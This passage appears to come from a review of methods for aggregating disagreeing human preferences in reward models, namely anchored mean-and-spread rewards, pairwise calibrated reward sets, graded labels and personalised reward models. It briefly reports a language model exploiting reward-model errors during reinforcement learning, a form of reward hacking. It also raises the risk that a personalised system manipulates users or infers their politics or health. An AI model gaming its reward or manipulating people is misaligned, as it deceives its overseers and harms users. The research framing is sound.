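A small margin can mean that everyone finds two answers similar, or that people care a lot and disagree. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to separate these cases by giving each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, as Zhang and colleagues did for MultiPref. The chance of preferring A is

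Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To match a four-to-one vote, the fraction must equal 0.84. A gap of 0.84 between the means with a combined spread of 1 achieves this, but so does a gap of 8.4 with a combined spread of 10. More votes don't help, because multiplying every mean and every spread by the same constant leaves all the predictions unchanged. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing either.

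Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, which are thresholds of quality. Each answer gets one label for whether it clears the low threshold and another for whether it clears the high one. In effect, the labels sort answers into bad, normal and good. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time, its quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

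That calculation assumes repeated judgements whose variation reflects how people differ. In the experiments, the anchor labels instead came from Skywork, an existing reward model, or from two DeepSeek language models. The researchers scored each answer once and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A single model score doesn't capture the variation between people, so these labels contain no direct information about how divisive an answer is.

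The preference labels were vote shares. The researchers treated "slightly" and "clearly" better as the same vote and counted a tie as half a vote for each side. They discarded pairs whose votes split evenly, which removed some of the clearest disputes. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with accuracy on RewardBench first and log loss in brackets. A model that always predicted 50% would have a log loss of 0.69.

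| Training data | Majority labels | Shares | Shares, with a spread | Shares, with a spread and Skywork anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6% (1.13) | 44.7% (0.73) | 48.1% (0.73) | 67.0% (0.63) |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5% (0.58) | 72.2% (0.60) | 68.7% (0.72) | 74.9% (0.59) |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8% (0.89) | 69.1% (0.81) | 65.7% (0.96) | 71.6% (0.72) |
| PersonalLLM | 68.6% (1.28) | 71.3% (0.72) | 70.6% (0.72) | 71.7% (0.64) |

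(PersonalLLM contains no human votes. Ten reward models take the place of raters.)

Training on majority labels gave higher accuracy on two datasets, and training on vote shares did so on two others. But shares gave a lower log loss on three datasets, often by a wide margin. This fits the theory, since majority labels push the model towards certainty even where raters disagreed. Model size also matters. With eight billion parameters, shares beat majority labels on MultiPref by 72.6% to 69.0%.

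Adding a spread without anchors didn't reliably help. The anchored model was the most accurate on all four datasets, but Skywork scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, so its labels may help simply by indicating which answers are good. Fang and colleagues didn't test this by training an ordinary reward model on the same labels. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the Skywork anchors raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points over the best method without anchors. The gain there would probably be larger if the anchors mainly helped the model represent human disagreement.

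The researchers also used reward models trained on MultiPref to choose among a language model's answers and to train it by reinforcement learning. A stronger reward model then scored the results. The language model soon learned to exploit errors in the reward models trained on majority labels or with an unanchored spread, while the anchored model remained stable.

Choosing answers by a low percentile of their reward distribution worked better than choosing by a high one. A low percentile penalizes uncertain answers, and it could also penalize divisive ones. Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while answer B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 60% of people prefer A, but B has the higher 25th percentile (0.16 against −0.35). A developer could use this rule to protect people who strongly dislike A, if the spread measures how much they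 dislike it.

### Several reward functions that split like the raters

A reward model trained on shares can predict that 20% of people prefer B and still give A the higher score every time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single score with a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. For the panel's pair, functions with 80% of the total weight should score A higher, and the rest should score B higher.

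Two reward functions, one for each group's ranking, fit the votes in the colour example when weighted 0.4 and 0.6, but no single set of scores does.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions is computationally hard in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares, but a small set can be approximately calibrated. If a developer picks k people at random and gives each person's reward function equal weight, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the pair's true vote share. This is at most 1/(4k), so some set of ten functions has an average squared error of no more than 0.025, a typical gap of about 16 percentage points. The argument proves that such a set exists but doesn't give a practical way to build it, because nobody observes people's complete reward functions.

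In practice, the researchers train one function at a time. The first fits the vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining errors. If the first function prefers A on the panel's pair, the set gives A a share of 1 instead of 0.8, so the next function trains towards a target of −0.2. Because the logistic function of this second function's margin can't go below zero, training pushes the second function to prefer B. The researchers then adjust all the weights to fit the shares as closely as possible.

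On MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, two to four reward functions were enough to match vote shares better than any single function that always picks the majority's choice. The improvement levelled off at about six functions. However, this comparison assumes that a single reward function predicts 100% of the vote for one answer, which gives a squared error of 0.04 when raters split four to one. An ordinary reward model predicts that split exactly if it scores the majority's choice 1.39 higher than the other answer. The all-or-nothing assumption better fits the language model that trains on the scores, since that model will tend to favour the higher-scoring answer however small the margin is.

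Training produces one language model for each reward function, and the researchers suggest three ways to use these models. A system can show users several answers or merge them into one, choose the model that best suits a user's stated preferences, or pick a model at random according to the weights. With random selection, a request for a goldfish poem would produce A's style four times in five. But if the panel had split the same way on drug doses, one patient in five would get the dose that most raters rejected. The researchers accept that the method may not suit highly contested or sensitive questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

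Pairwise votes also aren't enough to infer which combinations of preferences people hold. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair among three answers. Half may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so nobody puts B first. Or half may rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, so half put B first. Both populations produce the same votes on every pair, so a perfectly calibrated set may contain viewpoints that nobody holds.

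Another theorem shows that a developer can remove functions that disagree with people unusually often while keeping the set approximately calibrated. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but it could exclude an ordinary minority. If the same 20% of people disagree with the majority on every pair, the majority's reward function disagrees with a random person 20% of the time, and the minority's disagrees 80% of the time. A rule that removes functions with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement would remove the minority's function.

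The functions the method learned were less dramatic than this. The same paper lists the answers that five of them ranked highest for the question "Is the bible based upon facts?" All five answers were cautious and neutral, differing mainly in tone and emphasis. The researchers hand-picked this prompt, so it can't show how the method handles disputes in general.

### Putting strength back into the share

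All these methods can start from the share of votes for A, which depends only on how many raters chose each side. On the panel, the share is 0.8 whether the dissenter is confident and the majority unsure, or the reverse. A loss that uses vote shares as targets can therefore preserve the size of the minority but not how strongly it disagreed.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of voting methods for AI, distinguishes soft labels made by counting votes from those made by asking raters for probabilities or other detailed preferences. The table compares the two kinds of label on the panel and on a reversed panel, where the four raters are confident in A and the fifth leans to B. The graded row uses 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better".

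| How the developer builds the label | Panel | Reversed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Averaging grades | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Averaging stated probabilities | 0.48 | 0.87 |

To keep strength of preference, a developer can therefore average graded labels, as Liu and colleagues do, and use the average in place of the vote share. The numbers chosen for the grades then affect every method in this section.

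Under geometric averaging, the factor for the panel falls from 0.6 with counted votes to 0.22 with grades. With stated probabilities, B becomes the preferred answer, but the factor is only 0.036, so the pair has almost no effect. Training would treat a strong objection against four mild preferences almost as if nobody cared which answer won. The mean-and-spread model has a related problem, because a graded label of 0.61 can mean either that everyone finds the two answers nearly equal or that a few people strongly oppose one of them.

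Using grades in pairwise calibration changes what the weights mean. Functions with 39% of the weight would now prefer B, although only one rater in five does. If functions are selected at random, the fifth rater's strong objection would make B appear more often, which may be fair if that rater has more at stake. But the set would no longer reflect the proportion of people who hold each view.

### The case for personal reward models

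If people want different poems, it may be better to give each of them the poem they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a single reward signal serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a shared model will tend to be direct with everyone. Someone in the minority on formality, length and technical detail gets the majority's preference on all three. With a model for each person, the panel's fifth rater can have B while the others have A, and nobody needs to compare how strongly they feel.

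In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) ran a small demonstration with 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. The raters formed three groups of 20, which preferred short, detailed and technical answers. A single shared reward model correctly predicted 46.9% of choices, and separate models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But guessing would be right about half the time, so the shared model was an unusually weak baseline. The researchers also describe one group as the majority, although all three were the same size.

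Real preferences are harder to predict. In April 2026, *Personalized RewardBench* tested reward models on individual users' preferences in areas such as entertainment and personal development. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any area, and larger models weren't consistently more accurate. Newer models may do better.

In response to worries about the cost of personalisation, Gârbacea says that developers can store small adjustments to a shared model instead of a complete model per user, and that one graphics processor can already serve thousands of such adjustments. Personalisation also needs data about each person, and she points to methods that learn from a few examples. But *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting reward models to new users, warns that a reward model can overfit a person's limited feedback. A language model may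 then learn shortcuts that raise the reward without giving the person what they want.

Other risks grow as the predictions improve. A system that knows which arguments persuade someone can manipulate them, and it can infer their politics or health from apparently harmless choices. If it always gives them what they liked before, it may reinforce their biases and give them fewer chances to change their minds. The paper on pairwise calibration cites similar dangers as a reason for using only a few reward functions. Gârbacea considers the risks manageable if users can inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. She says personalisation benefits minorities without making the majority worse off, which seems too strong given the loss of privacy and the expense.

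Gârbacea would also limit what a system may personalise. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, while politically or emotionally sensitive subjects need safeguards. Facts, safety information and content that could harm others should stay the same for everyone. The goldfish poems can therefore differ from user to user but the drug doses can't, so a developer who relies on raters to judge the doses still has to combine their votes. She proposes setting the limits through open deliberation and rules that people can challenge. People who disagree about an answer may well also disagree about whether it should be personalised.
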